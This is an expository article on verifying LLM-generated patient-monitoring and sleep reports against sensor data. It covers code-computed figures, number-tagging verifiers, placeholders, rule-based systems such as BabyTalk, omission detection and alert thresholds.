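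Each share has to be measured on the errors that remain after the previous stage. The 69.5 percent from the hospital test, for example, already combines the first and last factors, because it covers all the unsupported propositions in the test, whether or not the rules could settle them. It doesn't include extraction, so if the extractor finds 92.9 percent of claims and misses false ones as often as true ones, the catch rate over the whole text falls to about 65 percent. Even that may be too high, since clinicians had reviewed the propositions first.

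With the illustrative values, the formula gives a larger gain from making more errors checkable than from improving the comparison. A perfect comparison would raise the catch rate only from 0.53 to 0.56, while making 80 percent of errors checkable would raise it to 0.71. A second sensor could make more errors checkable, and so could a writing system that makes fewer claims no sensor can check.

The first factor, the share of errors that can be checked, varies most between products. The same extractor and comparison rules catch about 80 percent of all errors when 90 percent of the errors are wrong numbers and times, but only about 27 percent when most errors are guesses about causes and 30 percent are checkable.

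## Limiting which numbers the model can write

A developer who controls the writing system can prevent many wrong numbers by having ordinary code compute the figures and using the language model only to put them into words. X-BCD works this way, but Civitarese and Bettini did not measure how much it helped. Cheng and colleagues measured the effect on sleep reports at Eight Sleep in *Think Fast, Talk Smart* (May 2026).

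### Four stages of a sleep report

The system in their study comments on one night of sleep at a time:

1. It gathers structured inputs: the night's sleep, heart and breathing figures, the user's recent history, and tags for things such as alcohol or stress.
2. Analysis code compares the figures with the user's baseline, ranks the results to choose one metric to report, and decides which possible causes have enough logged evidence. It then packs the chosen facts into a short handoff for the writer.
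3. A language model turns the handoff into a title, a finding and a suggestion, in a fixed format and with a single call. It may not recalculate numbers or add causes.
4. Code compares the finished report with the stored facts.

For the night of 23 February, the code chose heart rate variability and gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the comparison "34.2 vs 41.3 ms (-17%)". The model wrote that variability had dropped to 34 milliseconds, down 17 percent from baseline, changing the numbers only by rounding 34.2 to 34.

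The team ran the system on 280 nights from 20 users with six models, from the small GPT-5 nano to Sonnet 4.6. It also tried two setups, zero-shot and few-shot, in which the model does the analysis, selection and writing in one call. The zero-shot prompt contains the raw data, the rules and the output format. The few-shot prompt adds tables of metrics, worked examples and explicit instructions about numbers. In further tests, the team had a language model do one of the tasks normally done by code and left the others unchanged, to find out where the errors come from.

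Code calculated three error rates. Numeric error is the share of extracted numbers that conflict with the stored facts or have no support in them. Selection error is the share of reports about a metric other than the one the ranking rule picks. Attribution error is the share of reports that suggest a cause without the evidence the rules require. These are the averages over the six models, in percent:

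| Setup | Numeric error | Selection error | Attribution error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code does all the analysis | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| One call, few-shot prompt | 23.8 | 68.6 | 2.0 |
| One call, zero-shot prompt | 24.5 | 80.2 | 11.2 |
| A model does the comparisons | 16.9 | 41.3 | 7.3 |
| A model ranks the metrics | 1.2 | 65.8 | 8.7 |
| A model decides on causes | 1.5 | 2.5 | 24.5 |
| A model writes the handoff | 4.8 | 1.2 | 10.7 |

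For Sonnet 4.6 alone, numeric error was 14.9 percent with the few-shot prompt and 0.4 percent when code did the analysis. Most of the wrong numbers seem to arise in the comparisons, since numeric error jumps when a model does them instead of code. More surprisingly, numeric error rose to 4.8 percent when a model only had to pass correct facts to the final writer, so a model may change a correct figure each time it rewrites it.

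In the full results, the divided system also costs less than the one-call setup with the zero-shot prompt. It costs slightly more than the one with the few-shot prompt for all six models, although the abstract says it costs less than both.

### How far to trust the 0.7 percent

All three authors work for Eight Sleep and tested its approach on its own users. The 280 nights come from only 20 people. Neither fact is likely to explain a difference as large as 14.9 versus 0.4 percent, but a better prompt could probably have narrowed it, since the results varied so much with the prompt. Switching from the zero-shot to the few-shot prompt cut GPT-5 nano's numeric error from 54.2 to 3.4 percent but raised GPT-OSS-20B's from 15.5 to 38.9 percent.

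The 0.7 percent is the share of individual numbers that are wrong. If each report contains three numbers and errors occur independently, about 2 percent of reports contain a wrong number, so someone who reads a report every morning would see one about every seven weeks. At a per-number error rate of 14.9 percent, they would see one on more than a third of mornings.

The rate also covers only numbers that the parser extracts, so it may miss a claim without digits, such as "You slept about half as long as usual". It leaves out reports with no extracted numbers, so the denominators vary between setups, and Cheng and colleagues don't give them.

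The stored facts can also be wrong. The history in the record for 23 February runs from 9 to 23 February, so that night seems to be included in its own baseline. If 41.3 is the average of all 15 nights, the other 14 average 41.8, and the fall is 18 percent instead of 17. The difference is small, but this metric could never reveal it because it would be a shared failure. The zero for selection error is even less informative, since the same rule chooses the metric and defines the right choice.

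### Newer models

Newer models have since superseded the six in the study. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in November, tests a similar design with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-Max and Sonnet 4.6. Sensors measure vibration in a milling machine. Code classifies the cutting tool's wear as incipient, normal or severe, identifies the five measurements that most influenced the classification and how they are changing, and assigns an action such as replacing the tool. The model receives these results with detailed instructions and writes a report with about 20 numbers. A script then compares each number with the original.

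DeepSeek wrote 550 fully correct reports out of 552, Qwen 551 and Sonnet 543. Eleven of the 12 failures were timeouts or reports in a format the script could not read. The script checked the other 1,645 reports, which contain roughly 33,000 numbers, and found an error in one report.

With the same data and only a minimal prompt, DeepSeek passed the number check on 126 of 552 reports. The script probably could not read the other 426, which would make this result weak evidence that detailed instructions prevent wrong numbers. The script also checked qualitative statements and completeness, and the same 126 reports passed all three checks. If wrong numbers had caused the failures, some reports would have failed the number check but passed the completeness check. In a related test with an equally short prompt, unreadable output accounted for 203 of 207 failures.

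Models therefore seem able to copy numbers from a prepared record almost without error, at least with a good prompt. Newer models probably also make fewer mistakes than the Eight Sleep models when doing the comparisons themselves, but Chen and colleagues did not test that.

Limiting the numbers a model can write does not correct errors in the computed facts. The wear classifier scored 98.4 percent (macro F1, which gives each wear state equal weight) on tools that also appeared in its training data, and 55.9 percent on unfamiliar tools. A report on an unfamiliar tool can repeat the wrong wear state exactly and pass every check. In one of the paper's examples, the code classified a normally worn tool as severely worn, and the report repeated this along with the code's warning that someone should verify it.

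#### When the model writes the code

Fixed code suits a report with the same contents every night. It can't answer a user's question about how last month's steps affected their resting heart rate unless a developer anticipated it. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google research system in which the model plans an analysis and then writes code to carry it out. Seven data scientists wrote 173 tests for this code. It passed 75.5 percent of them at the first attempt and 79.0 percent after up to five rounds of correction, compared with 58.4 percent for code from the Gemini model alone.

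The tasks were hard and the Gemini 2 models are now old, but 79 percent is still far too low for a medical report that nobody checks. Planning was also weak. The plain model scored 5.3 percent on whether the plan dealt properly with missing or insufficient data, and the full system scored 66.5 percent. A developer can at least save the generated code and rerun it, which is impossible with a figure that a model produced directly.

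### Proof-Carrying Numbers

A model that copies almost every number correctly still leaves the reader unable to tell which number is the exception. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes that the software that displays the text should check each number and mark the ones that pass. Solatorio works at the World Bank and uses economic statistics as examples, but the method carries over easily to a patient whose heart rate averaged 61.7 last night:

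1. The data source supplies a structured record (Solatorio calls it a claim) with an ID, a quantity, a person or place, a time, a value and a unit. Here it holds the overnight mean heart rate for this patient and date, 61.7 beats per minute.
2. The model writes "your heart rate averaged 62" and wraps the 62 in a tag that contains the record's ID.
3. A verifier in the display software looks up the ID and compares 62 with 61.7 under a policy that the developer has declared in advance.
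4. If the comparison succeeds, the reader sees a mark beside the number. If it fails, the reader sees a warning. A number without a tag appears with no mark at all, which means "unverified".

The policy may demand an exact match, or allow rounding or equivalent forms such as "5K" for 5,000. It may also allow a tolerance, but only if the text contains a word such as "about". With *v* for the number in the text and *v*\* for the value in the record, the tolerance rule is

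|*v* − *v*\*| ≤ max(*δ*, *ρ*|*v*\*|)

where *δ* is a fixed amount and *ρ* a proportion. If *δ* is 2 and *ρ* is 0.05, the limit for 61.7 is about 3.1, so "about 64" passes and a plain "64" does not.

The rounding rule can accept a wrong number because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. Under whole-number rounding, "62.4" passes against 61.7 because both become 62. The admissible-rounding rule would reject "62.4" because no rounding of 61.7 gives that number.

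#### What the proofs cover

Solatorio proves that every number marked "verified" matches some record under the policy, and that every correctly tagged number that matches gets the mark. A number with a missing tag, an unknown ID or a failed comparison always stays unverified. Tightening the policy can remove marks but never add them. The display software adds the marks, so a model cannot verify a number by typing "verified" or a tick into its text.

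These proofs are short because the properties follow almost directly from how Solatorio defines the verifier. They are still useful, since no amount of testing could establish as much about a language model.

The method depends on three assumptions. First, the records have to be right. A number that matches a wrong record would still be marked as verified, as the faulty baseline in the sleep example would be. Second, each number has to match a single stored value, so analysis code would have to compute and store the difference before "up 6 from last week" could be verified. Solatorio leaves such derived values to future work. Third, the model has to tag its numbers. Solatorio says early experiments suggest that models do this reasonably often, but gives no figures. If a model tagged only 60 percent of its correct numbers, readers couldn't tell the other 40 percent from invented ones.

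Readers can also easily overlook a missing mark, especially tired patients reading on a phone. In a medical product, it seems safer to withhold any sentence with an unverified number than to show it unmarked.

The exact-match policy can also be too strict. In the paper's demonstration, the model writes that growth in the Philippines in 2024 "is projected to be" 5.69 percent. The stored value is 5.69201612823412, so the policy puts a warning on the figure even though it is rounded correctly. It puts no warning on the word "projected", although Solatorio elsewhere describes the 2024 figure as official.

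### Placeholders and required fields

*Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which the model writes the name of a data field instead of a number, and a program inserts the value. This prevents the model from miscopying numbers, though it can still choose the wrong field.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rarely chose the wrong field. Three of the researchers judged more than 99.5 percent of the references in 20 basketball reports correct. The researchers also tried searching finished text for values that occur in the data, but this linked numbers to the right field only 35 to 46 percent of the time because many fields hold the same value. An auditor tracing a "62" in a finished report faces the same problem, which is a strong reason to record the source while writing. People also checked texts annotated with references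 about 20 percent faster. The basketball reports scored slightly worse on text quality than ordinary model output, but short biographies mostly did not.

Placeholders don't stop a model from adding numbers of its own. In *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (Lehmann and Werthebach, 2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote 1,150 fictional German discharge letters. The model received no names, dates or other personal details and had to use placeholders, which a program filled in. In 40 letters the placeholders were broken or invalid. A second language model found 88 stray personal details in 75 letters, and 47 of them were ages. Most of the ages appeared in letters whose plan did not include one, so the model had no placeholder to use and invented an age.

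A monitoring system can handle this more simply by rejecting any draft that contains a digit or number word outside a placeholder. It would need a few exceptions, such as "24-hour".

A fixed output format can even cause a model to invent answers. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested 13 models on questions that the input could not answer, such as the mood of the replies to a post with no visible replies. In free text, GPT-5.5 pointed out the missing data 98 percent of the time. When the format included a required field for the mood, it invented an answer in all 40 attempts. Ten of the 13 models did so every time. Adding "insufficient evidence" as a permitted answer helped the leading commercial models, but all nine open-weight models ignored it. This matters for hospitals that run open-weight models on their own servers for privacy, as the Milan team does.

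A required field for "lowest oxygen overnight" might well have the same effect on a night when no one used the oximeter. Code can check whether readings exist, so it should fill in that field or remove it before the model starts writing.

### Correct numbers in false sentences

Suppose the code has correctly computed that a patient's overnight heart rate averaged 58 last week and 64 this week. On Tuesday oxygen fell to a low of 86 percent and stayed below 90 percent for 42 minutes. Every number in the following sentences comes from those facts:

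| Sentence | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| "Heart rate fell to 64 this week." | It rose |
| "Heart rate averaged 64 last week." | The 64 belongs to this week |
| "Oxygen averaged 86 percent on Tuesday." | 86 percent was the lowest reading |
| "Oxygen was below 90 percent for 42 minutes, which is nothing unusual." | None of the computed facts support the reassurance |

A verifier that compares each number with its record passes all four. Solatorio's proof allows this because it guarantees only that the number matches a record. The sentence may still be about a different quantity or week.

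An auditor that extracts full tuples could catch the first three errors, so a product that restricts numbers still needs to either audit the words around them or restrict those words too. Chen and colleagues compute the direction of each trend in code and check that the report matches it. A sleep system could go further and insert "rose from 58 to 64 beats per minute" as one block that the model may not alter. That removes the first two errors, but each block leaves the model less to write and makes the prose stiffer.

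### Reports written entirely by rules

A system in which code supplies every word has no language model that could hallucinate. Researchers built such systems for decades, and Reiter (2025), in *Natural Language Generation*, still considers them the best choice for some applications. For patient monitoring, the most useful experience comes from BabyTalk, a British project of the late 2000s that generated reports on babies in intensive care.

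Its first system, BT-45, summarized about 45 minutes of data. Its input was second-by-second readings of heart rate, blood gases, temperature and blood pressure, and logged events such as a blood transfusion. The software looked for patterns such as spikes and grouped related events, for example by treating three attempts to insert a line as one failed procedure. It then selected what was medically important and described it in English.

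*The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation* (Reiter, Gatt and colleagues, 2008) describes a test with 35 doctors and nurses and 24 sets of patient data. Each participant saw some cases as graphs, some as summaries by expert clinicians and some as BT-45 texts, and had three minutes per case to choose from 18 possible actions. The score was the proportion of appropriate actions they chose minus the proportion of inappropriate ones. The average was 0.39 with the clinicians' summaries, 0.34 with the BT-45 texts and 0.33 with the graphs. *When a Graph is Poorer than 100 Words* (2010) treats BT-45's near tie with the graphs as promising, since staff already knew such displays from the ward.

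This is better evidence than most recent studies offer, because it measures decisions instead of opinions about a text. It also shows where the rules failed. When the right response was to adjust the monitoring equipment, the clinicians' texts scored 0.59 and BT-45's only 0.22. BT-45 had often correctly identified the faulty readings but left them out as medically unimportant, so the reader had no hint that a sensor needed attention. When the right response was to do nothing, the scores were 0.61 and 0.43, partly because BT-45 was poor at describing a quiet period as a whole.

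Some of the software's texts were confusing even though the numbers were right. In one, blood oxygen "suddenly" decreases to 8.1 and soon afterwards "suddenly" decreases to 9.3. The reading had jumped to 19 in between, but the software had classified the jump as a sensor fault and left it out.

The rules could also produce a false sentence containing a correct time. In one case, staff tried three times to insert a line, starting at 13:53, and the last attempt began at 14:08. BT-45 always gave the start time of a group of events, so if the last attempt had succeeded, Reiter and colleagues explain, it would have written that the line went in successfully at 13:53. Checking that time against the log would not catch the error, because the first attempt did begin at 13:53.

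#### BT-Nurse on the ward

A later system, BT-Nurse, summarized whole 12-hour shifts from the electronic patient record. *BT-Nurse*, by Hunter, Freer and colleagues, reports a two-month test in the neonatal unit of the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh, where 54 nurses gave 165 ratings of summaries about babies in their own care. The nurses found the text understandable in 90 percent of ratings, accurate in 70 percent and helpful in 59 percent. Most of the other ratings were neutral, and 5.5 percent of all ratings disagreed that a summary was accurate.

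Of the 237 points in the nurses' comments, 109 were about missing content. Some of this was unavoidable, because BT-Nurse covered only breathing and circulation, two of the ten body systems that a full summary would include. But the rules also left out details that matter only occasionally. The summaries never included the size of a breathing tube, for example, and one nurse objected that the next shift needed to know that a very small baby had a size 2.0 tube. Reiter (2020), in *robust content selection*, argues more generally that accuracy is not enough and that it is hard to write rules that reliably choose the key information.

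Another 46 points concerned incorrect content, mostly because of software bugs. BT-Nurse sometimes listed problems as current after staff had resolved them, because it misread a database table. It made these false claims without using a language model, and an auditor that reused its database code would have confirmed them. 11 comments were about the language. One nurse wrote that the summary included a change in heart rate that the nurse had missed.

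Rules take a lot of work to build and adapt. The BT-Nurse team drew its medical rules from long sessions with a consultant and a senior nurse. Parents needed different text, and the University of Aberdeen's *Providing better information for parents and babies in neonatal intensive care* describes a separate system for them, BT-Family.

#### What a language model adds

Chen and colleagues recently estimated how much quality reports lose when templates replace a language model. Three machining engineers rated 100 sets of reports without knowing which method had produced each report. On a five-point scale for overall quality, DeepSeek's reports averaged 4.10. A basic template that listed the facts in fixed sentences averaged 3.06, and an improved template that grouped related facts and matched its wording to the urgency averaged 3.67. The improved template closed 59 to 77 percent of the gap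 between the basic template and DeepSeek, depending on the rating question.

The same researchers wrote the templates and proposed the language model, so someone who put more work into the templates might have narrowed the gap. The ratings also measure preference, whereas the BabyTalk experiment measured what clinicians did. But most of the benefit seems to come from organizing the facts well, and code can do much of that.

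A good template is probably better than a model for a two-line message about last night's sleep, because there is little to organize and the template leaves nothing for a model to get wrong. Templates are much harder to write for a summary of two years of changing habits, like those X-BCD writes for neurologists. For such a summary, it makes sense to let a model write the connecting prose, but to insert the comparisons as finished phrases and audit the result.

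## Events the report leaves out

An audit that starts from the text can check only the claims the text makes. If a weekly narrative gives the correct averages for heart rate and sleep but leaves out a 42-minute fall in oxygen, the auditor raises no flags, because it checks the oxygen readings only when a claim refers to them.

Model-based verifiers are also weak at detecting omissions, even when they read the whole source. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of such a verifier on notes of medical consultations. Each version scored a correct note and a copy with one error, using the transcript as evidence. The verifiers gave the flawed copy the lower score in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50 to 63 percent when a fact was missing. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give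 50 percent.

Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. This method flagged 24.6 percent of notes with a missing fact and 2.7 percent of complete notes. A single prompt that asked for the same procedure flagged 36.9 and 6.2 percent. Both methods missed most omissions, but listing the facts before checking the note is the right order, and a sensor auditor can copy it. The auditor can list events by applying fixed rules to the readings, without using a model.

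### Starting from the data

The auditor needs a second pass, separate from the check of the claims:

1. Apply written rules to the sensor data to find the reportable events, such as oxygen below 90 percent for at least 10 minutes.
2. Store each event's quantity, direction, most extreme value, start and duration.
3. Search the claims extracted from the narrative for one about the same quantity, direction and period.
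4. Flag every event that has no matching claim.

Zeba and colleagues' presence check works in this direction on hospital records. With sensor data, the rules in the first step also have to distinguish events from gaps.

When the auditor checks for omitted events, a claim that the extractor misses makes an event look unmentioned even though the narrative describes it. This causes a false alarm, which a clinician can dismiss by reading the narrative. When the auditor checks claims, the same error may let a false statement go undetected.

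*Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring*, by Shukla, Yuan and colleagues, defines two measures of completeness. For a narrative *y*, let *F* be the set of events that the rules find that day and *M* the set of measurement types that have data. Then

event recall = |{*f* in *F* : *y* mentions *f*}| / |*F*|

measurement coverage = |{*m* in *M* : *y* mentions *m*}| / |*M*|

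Suppose a day has data on heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and sleep, and two events: a fast heart rate and high blood pressure. The narrative "Blood pressure was high in the afternoon, and temperature was normal" mentions one of the two events and two of the four measurement types, so its recall and coverage are both 50 percent. The narrative "Heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and sleep data were available" mentions all four measurement types but neither event, so its coverage is 100 percent and its recall is zero.

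Recall is undefined on a day without events, because the formula divides zero by zero. If a developer counts such days as 100 percent, a system that never mentions any event will score well on healthy patients. The score also depends on whether the developer averages daily recall or pools all events. If a narrative mentions the only event on Monday and none of the nine on Tuesday, the daily average is 50 percent, but the recall over all ten events is 10 percent.

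Neither measure penalizes a narrative for including too much. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) asks language models to list the lines missing from poems and other texts. A model could achieve perfect recall by copying out the entire original, so the benchmark uses a score that also penalizes wrong answers. A monitoring narrative that repeats every reading would likewise have perfect recall but be useless.

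### The dementia-monitoring benchmark

Shukla, Yuan and colleagues applied these measures to data from TIHM, a British project that monitored people with dementia at home. The data cover 56 people and 2,803 patient-days, or about 50 days each (Palermo, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *TIHM*). Motion and door sensors recorded activity, a mat under the mattress recorded sleep, and participants measured their own pulse, blood pressure and temperature.

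The benchmark tests on 100 of these patient-days. A program creates the events, and no clinician reviewed them. The program creates an abnormality event when heart rate is below 50 or above 90 beats per minute, or when blood pressure or temperature leaves a similar fixed range. It creates a duration event when readings stay out of range for at least 30 minutes.

The language models received each day's data in one of three forms: raw readings as text, computed statistics with abnormal values already flagged, or plots. The table gives recall and coverage in percent. SummaC and AlignScore are standard metrics that use trained models to measure how well a source supports a text. GPT-4o-mini rated clarity from 1 to 5.

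| Input | Model | Abnormality recall | Duration recall | Coverage | SummaC | AlignScore | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | 0 | 46.4 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 3.27 |
| Raw text | Llama-3-8B | 0.0 | 0 | 41.4 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 4.00 |
| Raw text | Gemma-3-12B | 0.0 | 0 | 31.5 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 1.70 |
| Raw text | Gemma-3-27B | 2.1 | 0 | 15.6 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| Statistics | Llama-3.2-3B | 18.8 | 0 | 99.3 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 3.38 |
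| Statistics | Llama-3-8B | 33.3 | 40 | 94.2 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 4.00 |
| Statistics | Gemma-3-12B | 27.1 | 20 | 56.6 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 1.87 |
| Statistics | Gemma-3-27B | 36.7 | 60 | 15.6 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 1.79 |
| Plots | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 45.7 | 100 | 100.0 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 2.71 |

Even the best setup missed more than half of the abnormalities. The results with statistics are the most worrying, because those models left out most of the abnormal values even though these were flagged in their input.

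The standard scores did not track recall. Llama-3-8B received the highest clarity rating in the test whether it mentioned a third of the abnormalities or none. Gemini had the best recall but the worst AlignScore. AlignScore measures whether the source supports what a text contains, and a fully supported text can still leave out the most important event of the day, so this mismatch is not really a fault in the score.

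The first-pass audit might have caught some of these failures. In one of the paper's examples, a patient's systolic blood pressure reached 177 mmHg, but the summary included the sentence "Blood pressure remained within normal limits." Shukla, Yuan and colleagues count this as an omission, but it is also a false claim that a single reading disproves. The second pass would be needed only if the summary didn't mention blood pressure. The recall figures combine both kinds of omission.

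### Problems with the comparison

The table doesn't show whether plots are the best input, because only Gemini-2.5-Pro received plots, and it received nothing else. Gemini was also a much stronger model than the small Llama and Gemma models, so its lead may have little to do with the plots. It was instructed to look at one vital sign at a time and use fixed sentences for abnormal readings, while the other models described the whole day at once.

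The near-zero scores for raw text have a similar problem. The prompts for statistics and plots listed the normal ranges, but the prompt for raw text did not. Without those ranges, a model could not infer that the benchmark counted a heart rate of 95 as abnormal, especially since many clinicians would consider it normal.

The benchmark's keyword rule may also have lowered some scores unfairly, since "heart rate peaked at 130" might not count as a mention. But it didn't cause Gemini's misses, because Gemini's fixed sentences always satisfy the rule. An auditor that matches extracted claims to events would avoid most of this problem.

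The differences between the scores are also based on few events. The paper doesn't give the number of abnormalities in the test, but four of the six nonzero scores match 1, 9, 13 and 16 out of 48. If the total was about 48, Gemini's lead over Gemma-3-27B comes from roughly four events. The duration scores are all multiples of 20 percent, which suggests about five events. A score of five out of five would be compatible with a true recall as low as 48 percent. Such a small number of events would not be surprising, since participants usually measured pulse and blood pressure about once a day, and minute-by-minute sleep data exist for only 17 people.

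The most serious gap is that the paper reports no hallucination rate for any model, even though the abstract lists "hallucinated event mentions" among the things the protocol measures and the method flags claims that match no event. A system that described every vital sign as abnormal every day would get 100 percent for abnormality recall, and nothing in the published results would count against it.

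The benchmark is still the closest test of omissions in monitoring narratives because it uses real sensor data from homes. It is good evidence that older, mostly small models often left out abnormal readings, but it can't show which input works best or how current models perform.

### Who decides what is reportable

An omission exists only relative to a list of events that the narrative should mention, and people disagree about that list. The benchmark and the TIHM monitoring service drew different lines through the same data:

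| Measurement | An event in the benchmark | An alert in the TIHM service |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | Below 90 or above 140 mmHg | Below 80 or above 190 mmHg |
| Diastolic blood pressure | Below 60 or above 90 mmHg | Below 50 or above 110 mmHg |
| Heart rate | Below 50 or above 90 | Below 55 or above 100 |
| Temperature | Below 35.0 or above 37.5 °C | Below 35.0 or above 37.6 °C |

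The benchmark treats the omission of a 177 mmHg reading as dangerous, but neither that reading nor the peak of 188 mmHg in the paper's other example would have triggered a systolic alert in the service that collected them. The benchmark's limits and the service's limits can both be reasonable, because an alert led a monitoring team to contact the household, while a sentence in a report takes a few seconds to read. But the same report could have a recall of zero under one set of limits and 100 percent under the other.

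Fixed limits also ignore what is normal for a patient. David, Kolanko and colleagues (2023), in *Remote Monitoring of Physiology in People Living With Dementia*, followed 82 people at home and found that 45 percent of those with enough blood pressure data averaged at least 135/85 mmHg. With a limit of 140, some of these patients' reports would include the same event almost every day. Another patient's heart rate stayed between 40 and 50 after a heart attack, then rose to about 60 when surgeons fitted a pacemaker. A report based on fixed limits would leave out this important change because 60 is inside the normal range. Fixed limits ignore context too, since a heart rate of 110 is ordinary on a brisk walk but unusual during sleep.

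David and colleagues suggest setting limits from each patient's own history and updating them constantly. This would catch the effect of the pacemaker, but if blood pressure rises slowly over six months, the baseline rises with it and the program never finds an event. It seems best to use fixed limits for values that are dangerous in anyone and personal baselines for sudden changes.

#### Keeping the list short

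A report that listed every deviation would be unreadable. Sigvardt, Mølgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home*, monitored 98 people after they left a hospital in Copenhagen. Simple limits produced a median of 74 alerts per patient per day, so a weekly report that mentioned each one would need about 500 entries. Removing artefacts reduced the median only to 67, while rules that combined severity with duration reduced it to 5. These rules trigger an alert when oxygen saturation stays at or below 92 percent for an hour, 88 percent for 10 minutes, 85 percent for 5 minutes or 80 percent for 1 minute. The 42-minute fall to 86 percent would therefore qualify if saturation stayed at or below 88 percent for at least 10 consecutive minutes.

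Shorter lists of alerts can leave out warnings. Three patients had a serious medical event during monitoring or within a day of its end. In the 24 hours before these events, the simple limits produced 17, 22 and 34 alerts, and the stricter rules produced 0, 3 and 8. An auditor using the stricter rules would have had no alerts to look for in the first patient's report. However, the three counts from the simple limits were all well below the median of 74, so they would not have made these patients stand out either. Three cases are far too few to show which rules are safer.

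In *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency*, van Steenkiste, Lupgens and colleagues (2025) estimated that a Dutch blood pressure program could halve the number of alerts from single readings by raising its systolic limit by 10 mmHg and its diastolic limit by 5 mmHg. The program had based those limits on expert opinion because no guideline covered them. Raising an auditor's limits would likewise change its recall scores, even if the narratives stayed the same.

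A program could learn what to include from clinicians' past choices. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on records from 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would cover in the summary. For a new patient, the system takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences, and a language model checks which of them an AI-written summary leaves out. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidates for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 candidates per summary as meaningful omissions, compared with 3.3 when a language model judged importance directly.

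The ranking and the fixed limit of 100 are useful for sensor reports because they keep the list manageable. The learned model is harder to transfer because hospitals have decades of discharge summaries to train it on, but probably few sensor reports written by clinicians. A learned ranking also misses whatever clinicians habitually overlook, and readers can't inspect it as they can a written limit.

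Written rules for importance can make judgments more consistent. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade how much details mattered, the models agreed only slightly more often than by chance, with a kappa of 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric, agreement reached 0.66, although that comparison used a different pair of models and different details. For a monitoring product, clinicians should write the rules, and the report should show them so readers know which events the auditor looked for. The rules should cover sensor failures, which BT-45's rules often left out as medically unimportant.

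### Omissions in consultation notes

There is much more evidence about omissions in notes of medical consultations. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 write 450 notes, using 25 consultations and 18 different setups. Fifty doctors took part in checking them sentence by sentence:

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
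|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47 percent) | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45 percent) |
| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Could change diagnosis or treatment | 84 (44 percent) | 286 (16.7 percent) |

Omissions were nine times as common as hallucinations per note. The percentage for omissions is only a little over twice the percentage for hallucinations because the two have different denominators. Asgari and colleagues emphasize that a hallucination was more likely to be serious than an omission. But the notes contained more than three times as many serious omissions as serious hallucinations, so a checker that looked only for false statements would have missed most of the serious errors.

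Other studies also find many omissions. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found omissions in 15.4 percent of 565 notes from three commercial products. But the counts depend heavily on the standard that reviewers apply. When the same AI reviewers checked part of that study's list of possible errors of all kinds under two different instructions, they confirmed 9.3 percent under the strict one and 79.0 percent under the lenient one.

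The 3.45 percent from the consultations can't be compared with the 54 percent of abnormalities that Gemini missed in the dementia benchmark, because the first is a share of everything said in the consultation, including remarks that no note would mention, and the second is a share of abnormal readings only. The consultation studies support checking monitoring narratives for omissions, but they can't be used to predict how many an auditor would find.

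In one series of experiments by Asgari and colleagues, better instructions about style and headings reduced serious omissions from 61 to none in 25 notes. When GPT-4 extracted a list of facts before writing, serious omissions rose to 47, compared with 24 for a structured prompt. A monitoring system can avoid the model's extraction mistakes by computing its list of events in code. It still has to check the finished text, because the models in the dementia benchmark left out abnormal values that the program had already flagged for them.

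## Causes, diagnoses and degrees of certainty

A monitoring narrative can mention every important event, get every number right and still mislead readers about what the numbers mean. Suppose a patient's overnight heart rate averaged 58 beats per minute last week and 64 this week. A language model could add any of these sentences to the correct figures:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Unsupported cause | "Your heart rate rose because of stress." |
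| Inferred illness or mental state | "You are heading for burnout." |
| Too much certainty | "This is clearly a lasting change." |
| Alarming or reassuring tone | "This is a worrying jump", or "There is nothing to worry about." |

None of these sentences contains a number, so an auditor that only compares values will pass them all.

### Why heart-rate readings can't settle "because of stress"

The sentence about stress combines three claims: heart rate rose, the patient was stressed, and heart rate would have risen less without the stress. An auditor can check the first with simple arithmetic. The second is about stress, which a heart-rate sensor doesn't measure, and the third is about a hypothetical week without the stress, for which there is no sensor data.

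A patient's heart rate could follow exactly the same course in two different weeks, once because of trouble at work and once because of a heatwave. If the report says "because of stress" both times, a deterministic auditor must give the same verdict, since the text and the sensor record are identical. Accepting the claim would be wrong in the heatwave week, and marking it as contradicted would be wrong in the other, so the only safe verdict is "out of scope". More accurate readings wouldn't help, because the heart rate itself is the same in both weeks.

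Bedroom temperature readings could distinguish the two weeks, and a diary entry would support the claim that the patient was stressed. Neither would establish the cause, since a stressed patient may also have a cold. Some watches provide a stress score, but they often calculate it from heart rate and its variability, so using the score to explain a raised heart rate is circular.

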